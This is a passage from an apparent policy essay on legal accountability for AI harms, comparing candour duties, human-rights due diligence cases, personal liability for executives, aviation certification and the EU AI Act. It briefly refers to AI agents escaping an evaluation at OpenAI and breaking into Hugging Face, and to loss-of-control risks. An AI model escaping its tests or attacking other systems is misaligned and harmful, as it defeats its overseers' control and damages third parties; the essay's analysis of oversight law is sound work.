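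The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would replace the common law offence of misconduct in public office in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and add a duty of candour throughout the UK. Campaigners call the bill the Hillsborough Law after the football stadium where a crush in 1989 led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters. The police covered up their mistakes and blamed the supporters. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe four new offences in the version that left the House of Commons in July.

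| Proposed offence | What a prosecutor would have to prove | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty of candour | A person failed to cooperate with an inquiry, intending to impede it or, for some failures, reckless about doing so | 2 years |
| Misleading the public | An authority or official misled the public intentionally or recklessly, with significant or repeated dishonesty about a serious matter | 2 years |
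| Seriously improper acts | An office-holder used the office to gain a benefit or harm someone, and knew or should have known that this was seriously improper | 10 years |
| Breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury | An office-holder with such a duty intentionally or recklessly caused such harm, or a significant risk of it, and fell far below a reasonable standard | 14 years |

The last offence comes closest to a duty to take precautions, because prosecutors could bring a charge before anyone had died. But the ministry intends it for jobs such as firefighting and policing, and excludes honest mistakes and "finely balanced operational decisions". The health minister would probably not commit it by deciding against a testing law, though an inspector responsible for keeping lethal models out of hospitals might commit it, if Parliament created such a post.

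The duty of candour would matter more for AI. Officials who know they hold relevant information would have to tell an inquiry or inquest without being asked. Once the inquiry directed them to help, they would have to give all reasonable assistance, without protecting their own position. The head of a public body would have to take all reasonable steps to make the body comply. After bereaved families objected to leaving out the intelligence services, the government agreed to include the services, with a "secure process" for sensitive material, as Lawless (2026) reports in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*.

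Some private companies would owe this duty too, including those that worked directly for a public body and whose service significantly affected the public in the incident under investigation. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a supplier of defective software in a case like that of the Post Office, which prosecuted branch managers based on faulty accounting records. A developer that sold the medication model directly to NHS hospitals could therefore owe candour to an inquiry into the injuries. A company under this duty could not choose the dates for the inquiry, whereas OpenAI could limit its outside investigators to one week in July.

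All this would happen after the injuries. For everyday work, the bill would require public bodies to adopt codes of ethics that include candour, but each body would choose its own penalties for breaking its code. Officials who know they will have to tell the truth later may be more careful now, but the bill does not require them to be.

The bill is not yet law. The Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026, and Lawless expected the House of Lords to follow within weeks. But UK Parliament's official record, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, still showed it in the Lords on 26 November, with a text dated 21 October.

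One remaining dispute is about how far the bill should cover legislators. The new misconduct offences would apply to members of both Houses, but the offence of misleading the public would apply to them only when they act as ministers or in another public role that the bill covers. The government defends this limit on the grounds that ordinary members do not take decisions for the state. According to ExecProsec's petition *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, Parliament will vote on the issue on 7 December. If the Lords change the bill, the Commons must consider the changes before the bill can become law.

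### What courts have required of states

European human rights law differs from *DeShaney*. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights did not require the claimant to identify a particular guilty official. It held that Turkey had violated the right to life because a state must regulate dangerous activities and take practical steps against risks it knows or ought to know about.

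Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, used similar reasoning about climate change, a much more diffuse danger, when it sued the Netherlands on behalf of the country's residents. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had argued that this was a political choice. The court held that the state had a legal duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to do its part, but could choose the measures. It took the 25% figure from a range of 25% to 40% that the UN's climate science panel had published for developed countries and that the state had long accepted.

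The government closed one coal plant early and announced further limits on the others. Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25% below the 1990 level, so the state met the order, though the pandemic and a mild winter helped considerably. Emissions rose again in 2021, and in 2022 the government lifted a limit on coal power because of the gas crisis. The judgment changed policy, but its share of the reduction is hard to determine.

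In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (April 2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had failed to protect the members of an association of older women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. The court required states to quantify their remaining emissions with a carbon budget or an equivalent, set a timetable and interim targets for carbon neutrality, keep these up to date, and carry them out in good time. It did not set a percentage by which states must cut emissions. States have little freedom to decide whether to pursue these goals, but they have a lot of freedom in choosing how to meet them.

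Both chambers of the Swiss parliament responded to the judgment in June 2024 by declaring that Switzerland was already doing enough. The government said much the same that August, citing a climate law it had revised before the judgment. The committee of European governments that supervises compliance did not accept that this settled the matter, and in March 2025 it asked for more information, including about the carbon budget. The committee can keep asking for information, but it cannot change Swiss law.

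The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025 has the widest reach. The court set the stringent standard of diligence described earlier and advised that the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate binds every state, including those outside the climate treaties. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies, but it is then responsible for its own lack of care, not for the companies' emissions themselves. It may have to end the breach and compensate other states that can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and their losses.

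However, the UN General Assembly had requested an advisory opinion, which is not binding and does not order any particular government to act. The US had begun leaving the Paris climate agreement before the opinion and completed its withdrawal in January 2026. The opinion's influence will come mainly through national courts and later cases between states.

### From emissions to AI

Some of the harms from AI are foreseeable enough for this kind of claim. Since the Hugging Face attack, no government can plausibly say it could not have imagined AI agents escaping from a test and breaking into another company. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of climate change is much more disputed, but due diligence does not require certainty. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm.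 However, they apply only to harm through "physical consequences", and an attack through computer networks does not fit that description neatly.

The lack of a benchmark is a bigger obstacle. A tonne of carbon dioxide has roughly the same effect wherever it comes from, so scientists can add up emissions and judges can ask whether a country is doing its share. Nobody can measure AI risk in this way. Even the AI Act's computing threshold does not measure how dangerous a model is. The International AI Safety Report, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in 2025 for about thirty governments, assesses the evidence but deliberately recommends no policies. A court that wanted to order a state to reduce AI risk by a quarter would have no baseline for measuring the reduction.

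The Swiss case offers a more promising approach, because a court can ask whether a state has a framework, whether it includes deadlines, and whether officials follow it. A European government that had read repeated warnings about a kind of AI model and left it entirely unregulated might well lose in court. A government with weak rules would be much less likely to lose, since the court would give it wide discretion in choosing how to regulate. Similarly, Boeing's board had no safety committee when the first shareholder suit went ahead, but had one by the time the court dismissed the second. Even the demand for a framework in the Swiss case relied on numbers that have no equivalent in AI.

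Enforcing a state's duty in court also requires someone who is allowed to sue. The European Court of Human Rights let the Swiss association bring its case but rejected the individual women's claims, because it did not want to let anyone with a general concern about the climate sue. On the same day, in *Duarte Agostinho*, it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. A French patient could therefore complain that France had failed to protect her from a foreign model, but probably not that the developer's home country had failed to regulate it. The court has no jurisdiction over the US or China, where most of the leading developers are based.

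American courts are unlikely to intervene. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that there was strong evidence of climate danger and of the government's part in it, but dismissed a suit by 21 young people because judges could not design and supervise a national plan to address the danger. Courts would face the same difficulty with a plan for AI, and there is less agreement about what that plan should contain.

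Another state could bring a claim under international law. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters, because no state may knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and disabled hospitals in Canada, Canada could argue that the US had known of the danger and had not done what it could to prevent it. But the court can decide a case only if both states have consented, and the US withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, so Canada would probably have to rely on diplomacy.

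Legal scholars have begun to work out what diligence over AI would involve. In a 2021 article on cyber operations, Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argued that states already have a "patchwork" of protective duties that apply online, so nobody needs to prove that a single new rule exists. Bérénice Boutin extended the analysis to military AI in 2023. She argued that a state can be responsible even before it deploys a system, if it failed to make sure during development or purchase that the system could comply with international law. It may also be responsible, she argued, in connection with what private companies do. This would give a state a reason to test what it buys. Her argument is less helpful for a commercial model that the state neither bought nor used, because one has to show that the government should have controlled someone else's product.

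The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments that join to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They can choose how to apply the convention to private companies, and need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The parties review one another's reports, but the treaty provides no court where an injured person can enforce it.

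## Laws that make named managers answer for safety

A government that regulates AI developers must choose whom to punish when something goes wrong. If it fines the company, the shareholders pay, and the executive who skipped the safety test may lose nothing. Several countries therefore have laws that hold individual leaders responsible for safety, describe the care they must take, and let a public authority fine or prosecute them. Such a law leaves most of the choice of precautions to the company, which a technical rule does not. Because a public authority can enforce it, it also doesn't depend on a shareholder having a reason to sue, as a director's duty to shareholders does.

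### Six steps in Australian law

Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) places an unusually detailed safety duty on company officers. Section 27 requires each officer to exercise due diligence to ensure that the company protects its workers as far as is "reasonably practicable" and keeps its work from putting other people's health and safety at risk. Officers often include board members, the chief executive and the chief operating officer, according to SafeWork NSW, the New South Wales regulator. The federal Act mainly covers federal public bodies, but every state except Victoria has a close copy that covers private companies.

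Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to do six things. The table applies them to the chief executive of the frontier developer that wants to sell hospitals a medication model.

| What section 27 requires | What the chief executive might do |
|---|---|
| Keep up-to-date knowledge of safety matters | Read regular briefings on how such models fail, including incidents at rival developers |
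| Understand the company's operations and their hazards | Learn who in a hospital checks the model's output, and what happens when patient records contradict each other |
| Ensure that the company has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to remove or reduce risks | Give the safety staff the people and computing time for the missing test, and see that they run it |
| Ensure that the company has processes for receiving and considering information about hazards and responding in time | Let any researcher report a failed test to someone who can stop the release, and set a deadline for the answer |
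| Ensure that the company has, and carries out, processes for meeting its legal duties | Assign people to train staff, report serious injuries and comply with the regulator's notices |
| Verify that the company provides and uses all this | Have an outside tester repeat some of the tests, and read the results as well as the slides |

The decision to release the model untested would be much harder to defend under this law than in Delaware, where the directors probably met their duty by spending an afternoon asking honest questions. An Australian court would consider how likely and how serious the harm was, what the company knew or should have known, and what precautions were available. Only then would it consider whether the cost of those precautions was "grossly disproportionate to the risk". Two months of lost sales would probably not be grossly disproportionate to the risk of poisoning patients.

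The Act might not apply to this case, though. It covers risks from a company's work, and the developer could argue that using the finished model is the hospital's work. Designers and suppliers of workplace equipment have their own duties, but it is unclear whether software counts as equipment. The Act also protects only health and safety, so it would be a poor fit for an attack on computer systems like the one on Hugging Face.

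However, the six steps closely describe the diligence that was needed in the weeks before that attack. OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the evaluations, and section 27 requires a company to use its safety resources as well as have them. The warning from May did not fully reach the people who restarted the evaluations in July, which is a failure of the fourth step. The steps also remove the advantage that Delaware law gave a Boeing director who did not ask questions, because an officer who reads that a regulator has taken formal action and never asks why can hardly claim to be keeping informed.

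Comcare's *Duties of officers*, guidance from the federal regulator, describes the duty as proactive and separate from the company's own. Prosecutors can charge an officer even if the company has not been convicted and nobody has been hurt. An officer who simply fails to exercise diligence faces a fine. An officer who negligently or recklessly exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury can go to prison for up to 15 years, or up to 25 years if a negligent or reckless breach causes a death. New South Wales has banned insurance against fines under its version of the law since 2020.

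Under the present duty, the prosecutor has to show that the officer was not diligent. An older law in New South Wales extended the company's liability to everyone "concerned in the management" and left them to prove a defence, as Colin Biggers & Paisley's *A company's leaders have personal responsibility for health and safety compliance* explains. The present duty is fairer to an officer whose company has an accident despite proper checks.

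New Zealand has a very similar duty, and in 2024 an Auckland court convicted Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of the city's port, of breaching it. A falling container had killed Pala'amo Kalati, who was working at the port at night. The port had rules about staying clear of cranes, but the judge found that Gibson had not done enough to make sure the company checked whether night-shift workers followed them. The court fined him NZ$130,000. An AI executive could be in a similar position if the company's safety framework required staff to pause a dangerous run and nobody checked whether they did.

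### Responsibility maps for bankers

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, British regulators struggled to work out which bankers were responsible for committee decisions. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior executives were sheltering behind an "accountability firewall", as the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn recounts.

The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry, is meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a bank keeps a map that shows how these fit together. A regulator generally has to approve managers before they take up the role. If the bank later breaks a rule, the manager may have breached a "duty of responsibility". The regulator has to prove that the bank broke the rule, that the manager was responsible for that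 activity at the time, and that he or she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The original plan was to presume that the manager was at fault, but the government dropped this before the regime started, according to Mondaq.

The regime's conduct rules contain a similar test, and regulators have applied it to a technology executive. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved the accounts of its roughly five million customers to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurance of its own readiness without making sure that the bank had examined the basis for that assurance. Unlike a shareholder suing in Delaware, the regulator did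 not have to prove bad faith. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct, also forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff.

Such cases are rare. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. It fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for his own behaviour in trying to identify a whistleblower, not for poor oversight. The law firm HSF Kramer obtained figures showing that the FCA opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024. Another firm, Ashurst, counted seven in the next nine months, three of them against chief executives.

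In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals and 7 firms, but those figures do not separate senior managers from other individuals. Many of the FCA's actions against individuals in the summer of 2026 followed earlier court findings of fraud or dishonesty, according to Global Relay's *Why the City's enforcement drop signals stronger supervision, not leniency*.

The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to help halve the regime's administrative burden. Firms could notify regulators of some appointments instead of waiting for approval. The plans would also remove from statute the yearly certification of less senior staff and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities, which regulators could replace with lighter versions. Senior managers would still answer personally for their areas. The bill had reached its committee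 stage in the House of Lords by July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

### Guilt without knowledge

American food and drug law is much harsher on executives, because under the responsible corporate officer doctrine courts can convict them without proof that they knew of a violation. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a jury's conviction of the head of a small Buffalo company that had shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs. The Court accepted that the law could put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

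*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. His staff told him that the local manager was dealing with the problem, but inspectors found rodents again a few months later. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction, for which he had been fined $250. It held that a responsible officer must look for violations, correct them and take measures to prevent them. An officer has a defence if he was powerless to do so, but not if he trusted the wrong subordinate.

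Later penalties have been heavier. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company that caused a large salmonella outbreak, to three months in prison each. Paul Kruse, Blue Bell's chief executive during the listeria outbreak, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the same law in 2023 and agreed to pay $100,000.

A prosecutor can use the doctrine only where a statute makes the underlying act an offence. If the medication model counted as a medical device and the developer sold it in breach of the rules for devices, the chief executive might already be at risk of prosecution. Most uses of a general-purpose model fall under no such rules. Convicting AI executives without proof of fault would also be harder to justify than convicting the head of a food company over rats in a warehouse, because experts still disagree about what precautions a frontier model needs.

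### Signatures, information and cybersecurity

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign its annual and quarterly reports. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that it is not misleading as far as they know, and that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

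Someone who signs a report cannot easily claim not to have read it, but prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to face trial under this provision, although several of his former finance chiefs had admitted fraud and testified against him.

California considered requiring a similar signature for AI. According to the California Legislature's records, a draft of its 2024 bill SB 1047 would have made a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Legislators later removed the criminal penalty, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill. He objected mainly to imposing "stringent standards" on even the basic functions of large systems, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*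 (2025).

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes managers of online platforms answerable for a narrower set of failures. The regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. If the company withholds or falsifies the information, that manager commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. An officer can also be guilty of some failures to protect children through consent, connivance or neglect, but only if the company has disobeyed an Ofcom order to take specific steps. The maximum prison sentence is two years.

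This gives managers plenty of warning, but it also means the law does little about carelessness that the regulator has not yet noticed. The offence about information could still work well for AI, because a legislature would not have to decide how safe a model must be before making a research chief personally answerable for giving a regulator complete test results.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity at organisations such as energy suppliers, hospitals and cloud providers. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve security measures, oversee them and take training. National law must also make it possible to hold managers liable for violations. At the most critical organisations, authorities can seek a temporary ban on a chief executive if other enforcement has failed. But governments have some choice over the form of liability. Germany's version makes managers liable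 to their own company under ordinary company law, which again raises the problem of relying on a company to sue its own leaders.

### Evidence that conduct changed

Senior managers covered by the British banking regime speak well of it. UK Finance, the industry's trade association, surveyed 60 of them at 25 banks and concluded that the regime had produced "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk", as Mondaq reported. It found less evidence of change among other staff. The survey suggests that the managers noticed who was accountable for what, but it is weak evidence that the regime changed behaviour, because they were describing their own improvement and there was no comparison with bankers outside the regime.

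Stronger evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marriage laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws covered only couples who married afterwards, so some bankers had more of their household's wealth at stake than others. Banks whose managers had the protection borrowed more heavily and lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The difference was largest where the wife came from a wealthy family. Personal exposure to loss apparently made bankers more careful. But these bankers stood to lose a large part of their household's wealth, while Abarca's fine was modest.

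Evidence about executive certification is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined more than 8,000 American companies between 1987 and 2005. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies relied less on accounting adjustments to flatter their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The study compares periods, so it cannot separate the effect of certification from the effects of the Act's other reforms or the shock of the scandals. But it suggests that if executives had to certify only the tests on AI models they release, they might take more of their risks with models that stay inside the company.

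The effect of Australia's officer duty is harder to isolate because most states that adopted it replaced the rest of their workplace safety law at the same time.

### Objections to personal liability

Critics of the British regime point to the small number of penalties. Its defenders reply that approving managers and intervening early prevents breaches that would otherwise need punishing. Simon Morris, a financial services lawyer, told Global Relay that a board "nods off" when it hears about company fines but pays attention when directors could themselves be fined or disqualified. That is plausible, but a low number of penalties alone doesn't show whether managers are behaving well or regulators are not looking.

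The complaint about paperwork has better support. Firms told the UK government that yearly certification meant thousands of individual assessments, and some thought the certificate had become a formality. The government's answer is to cut the forms and keep personal accountability, which seems right, because an AI company doesn't need thousands of certificates to record who can stop a training run. An executive who fears prosecution will still want extensive records, so it helps that section 27 also requires officers to verify what staff are doing.

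A named manager can also become a scapegoat. At TSB, the regulators fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive. An AI company might likewise give its head of safety all the legal responsibility without the power to delay a launch. Australian law guards against this by barring people from transferring their duties to others. Several people can hold the same duty, and each must meet it as far as they can influence the matter. A chief executive who refused to pay for a test could not avoid responsibility by blaming the head of safety who had asked for it.

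Making managers personally accountable may lead some good candidates to refuse the job. Several firms told the UK government that this puts off international recruits, particularly Americans. Someone who would run a dangerous project only with immunity may be the wrong person to run it, but few people understand frontier models well, and an AI company can't easily replace a safety chief who leaves. The risk of losing such people is a reason to place the duty on whoever controls budgets and launch dates, and to treat reasonable effort as a full defence.

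Managers may also struggle to show they took reasonable steps when an AI system acts largely on its own and human control is hard to demonstrate, according to Simmons & Simmons' summary of the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026. No respondent wanted to abandon the accountability model, and the review recommended clearer guidance. But difficulty in monitoring a system is a weak excuse for a developer. If nobody could properly supervise hundreds of agents, running them may itself have been unreasonable.

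### Who answers inside an AI developer

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI details how to divide responsibility inside a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's safety rules, sets out one arrangement that meets this part of the Code. Under this arrangement, a board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages severe risks. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not run research or products. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role tells the board whether the company's risk management is adequate.

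The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company does not retaliate against employees who report well-founded concerns to the authorities.

Under this arrangement, a head of research cannot treat safety as another department's problem, and the person who checks the head of research is not responsible for launching products. But the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, and the developer would pay any fine under the Act. Europe has therefore adopted something like the British responsibility map without the manager's personal duty.

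American state law is similar. A version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would require a developer's safety protocol to name senior staff as responsible for compliance, but being named would not in itself expose them to a penalty. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, also imposes its fines on the company.

China comes closer to personal liability through its data laws. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators penalize violations through other laws, including these. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 1 million yuan for managers directly responsible for a serious violation, who can also be barred from senior posts. But these penalties apply to the misuse of personal data, not to the release of a dangerous model.

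American politicians proposed much tougher measures in the autumn of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years (Ganglani, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI helps people commit crimes (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, 2026). Managers are not automatically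 guilty of a crime their company commits, so whether they would be liable under these last two proposals would depend largely on the wording.

The economist Dean Baker thinks existing criminal law would be enough if prosecutors used it. In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (Baker, 2026), he argues that this is safer than giving federal officials he distrusts control of a new regulator. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, wants personal consequences for executives who knowingly put the public at risk. Requiring proof that executives knew of the risk would spare honest ones, but it might excuse people who restart a dangerous evaluation without having received the full warning, as happened at OpenAI. Under a duty like Australia's, a prosecutor could ask why they had not received the full warning.

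## Binding safety rules and the regulators behind them

A prosecutor can question an executive's diligence only after the event, and the outcome depends on what a court considers reasonable. Legislators can settle some of these questions in advance by writing precautions into binding standards. Commercial aviation relies on such standards more than almost any other industry, and its history also shows the risk of a regulator letting a company check its own work.

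### How an airliner gets approved

An American manufacturer cannot deliver a new airliner until the FAA has approved its design by issuing a type certificate. The strictest design rules apply to aeroplanes with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 19,000 pounds, so manufacturers know in advance whether they must follow them. The required level of safety is almost as exact, since a failure that would prevent a safe landing must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as roughly once in a billion flight hours.

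The manufacturer has to supply the evidence. It agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show that it complies with each, then does the calculations, laboratory work and test flights. Nobody can test software for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so the DO-178C standard governs how engineers write and check it. The standard requires more evidence where a fault could do more damage, and the most critical programs have to meet 71 objectives.

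The FAA also inspects the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. If the agency is dissatisfied, it can withhold a certificate, fine the manufacturer or ground the fleet.

For almost sixteen years before January 2025, no accident to a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. Pilot training, air traffic control and independent accident investigation also contributed to this record, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to certification. But certification places the burden of proof on the manufacturer, unlike in the hospital example, where the developer could sell an untested model because no statute prohibited it.

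### Boeing checks Boeing

The FAA certified the 737 MAX through this process in March 2017, before its two fatal crashes. The agency has never had enough engineers to examine everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing.

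The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it operate at low speeds, but the FAA's engineers did not get a full account of the change. The software relied on a single sensor. Boeing had classified a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds, so MCAS did not have to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing later admitted in its criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

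Delegation was only part of the problem. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix its software. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. So a regulator with the information and power to act may still hesitate to ground a major exporter's best-selling aircraft.

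Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and forbids managers to interfere with employees who do checks on the FAA's behalf. But in September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a colleague to sign off a 737 MAX to meet Boeing's delivery schedule, even though the colleague thought the plane did not comply.

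The FAA moved much faster after the door plug blew out in January 2024. Nineteen days later it barred Boeing from raising production above 38 MAX aircraft a month, and it kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42. For much of that period Boeing built fewer than 38 a month, so the limit mainly prevented growth. A regulator of AI could similarly cap the size of a developer's next training run until the developer had repaired its test environment.

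### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding safety regime for frontier developers, though its requirements are much less exact than the FAA's. Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities could harm the public or the European market on a large scale. Models above the computing threshold described earlier are presumed to belong to this class. Their developers must test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models and their hardware adequately secure.

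Words such as "adequate" are open to interpretation. A developer can make them more concrete by following the Code of Practice, which commits every signatory to examining four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatory then decides what level of each risk is acceptable and justifies its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code is more precise on some matters, such as the five days a signatory has to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

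Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission, though Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

None of this would clearly have required the test of the medication model. Injuries at several hospitals, though serious, may be too local to count as a systemic risk. The EU's rules for medical devices and the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses would fit the case better.

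The European Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to do much more than read what developers choose to send. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand every level of access that a developer's own employees have, including access to the source code and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. It can have the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are trying. It can also appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

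If an evaluation raises serious concern, the European Commission can ask for safeguards. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it provisionally finds that the developer has broken the Act. But these last measures concern sales, so keeping a model off the market would not by itself stop the developer from running it internally, as OpenAI was doing in July.

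The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A developer can be fined even if a breach was only negligent, and also for refusing access or giving misleading information. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

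### Writing a plan and keeping to it

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, having vetoed a tougher bill the year before. The California Governor's Office described the law's contents as "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

A large developer must publish a framework that sets out its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its internal governance. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the other main duties. The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, update the framework yearly, and send the state's emergency office a quarterly assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not lie about any of this. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm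 O'Melveny.

A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". California requires a developer to choose its own thresholds and keep its commitments, whereas the FAA sets a limit on how often a manufacturer's product may fail catastrophically. Under SB 53, the developer in the hospital example could not be at fault for skipping a test that its framework never mentioned. The law also covers only catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

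Senator Scott Wiener's office, which wrote SB 53, presented the bill as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that a careful developer would not lose out to one that abandoned its promises. This approach also meant the state did not have to guess the right safety threshold for a technology that changes every few months. But a developer can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accused OpenAI in February 2026 of the first breach of SB 53, complained to Fortune (2026) about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

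The final version of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both use the same definition of a reportable incident as California's law, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The RAISE Act's sponsors originally wanted developers to report a wider range of incidents. The San Francisco Public Press described that earlier version as covering the "escape" of a model and other events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

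### Washington's informal licence

The US government has no general safety statute for frontier models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported. The department used export controls, the rules on giving sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic was able to restore the models on 1 July.

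An executive order that same month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the arrangement works like a licence.

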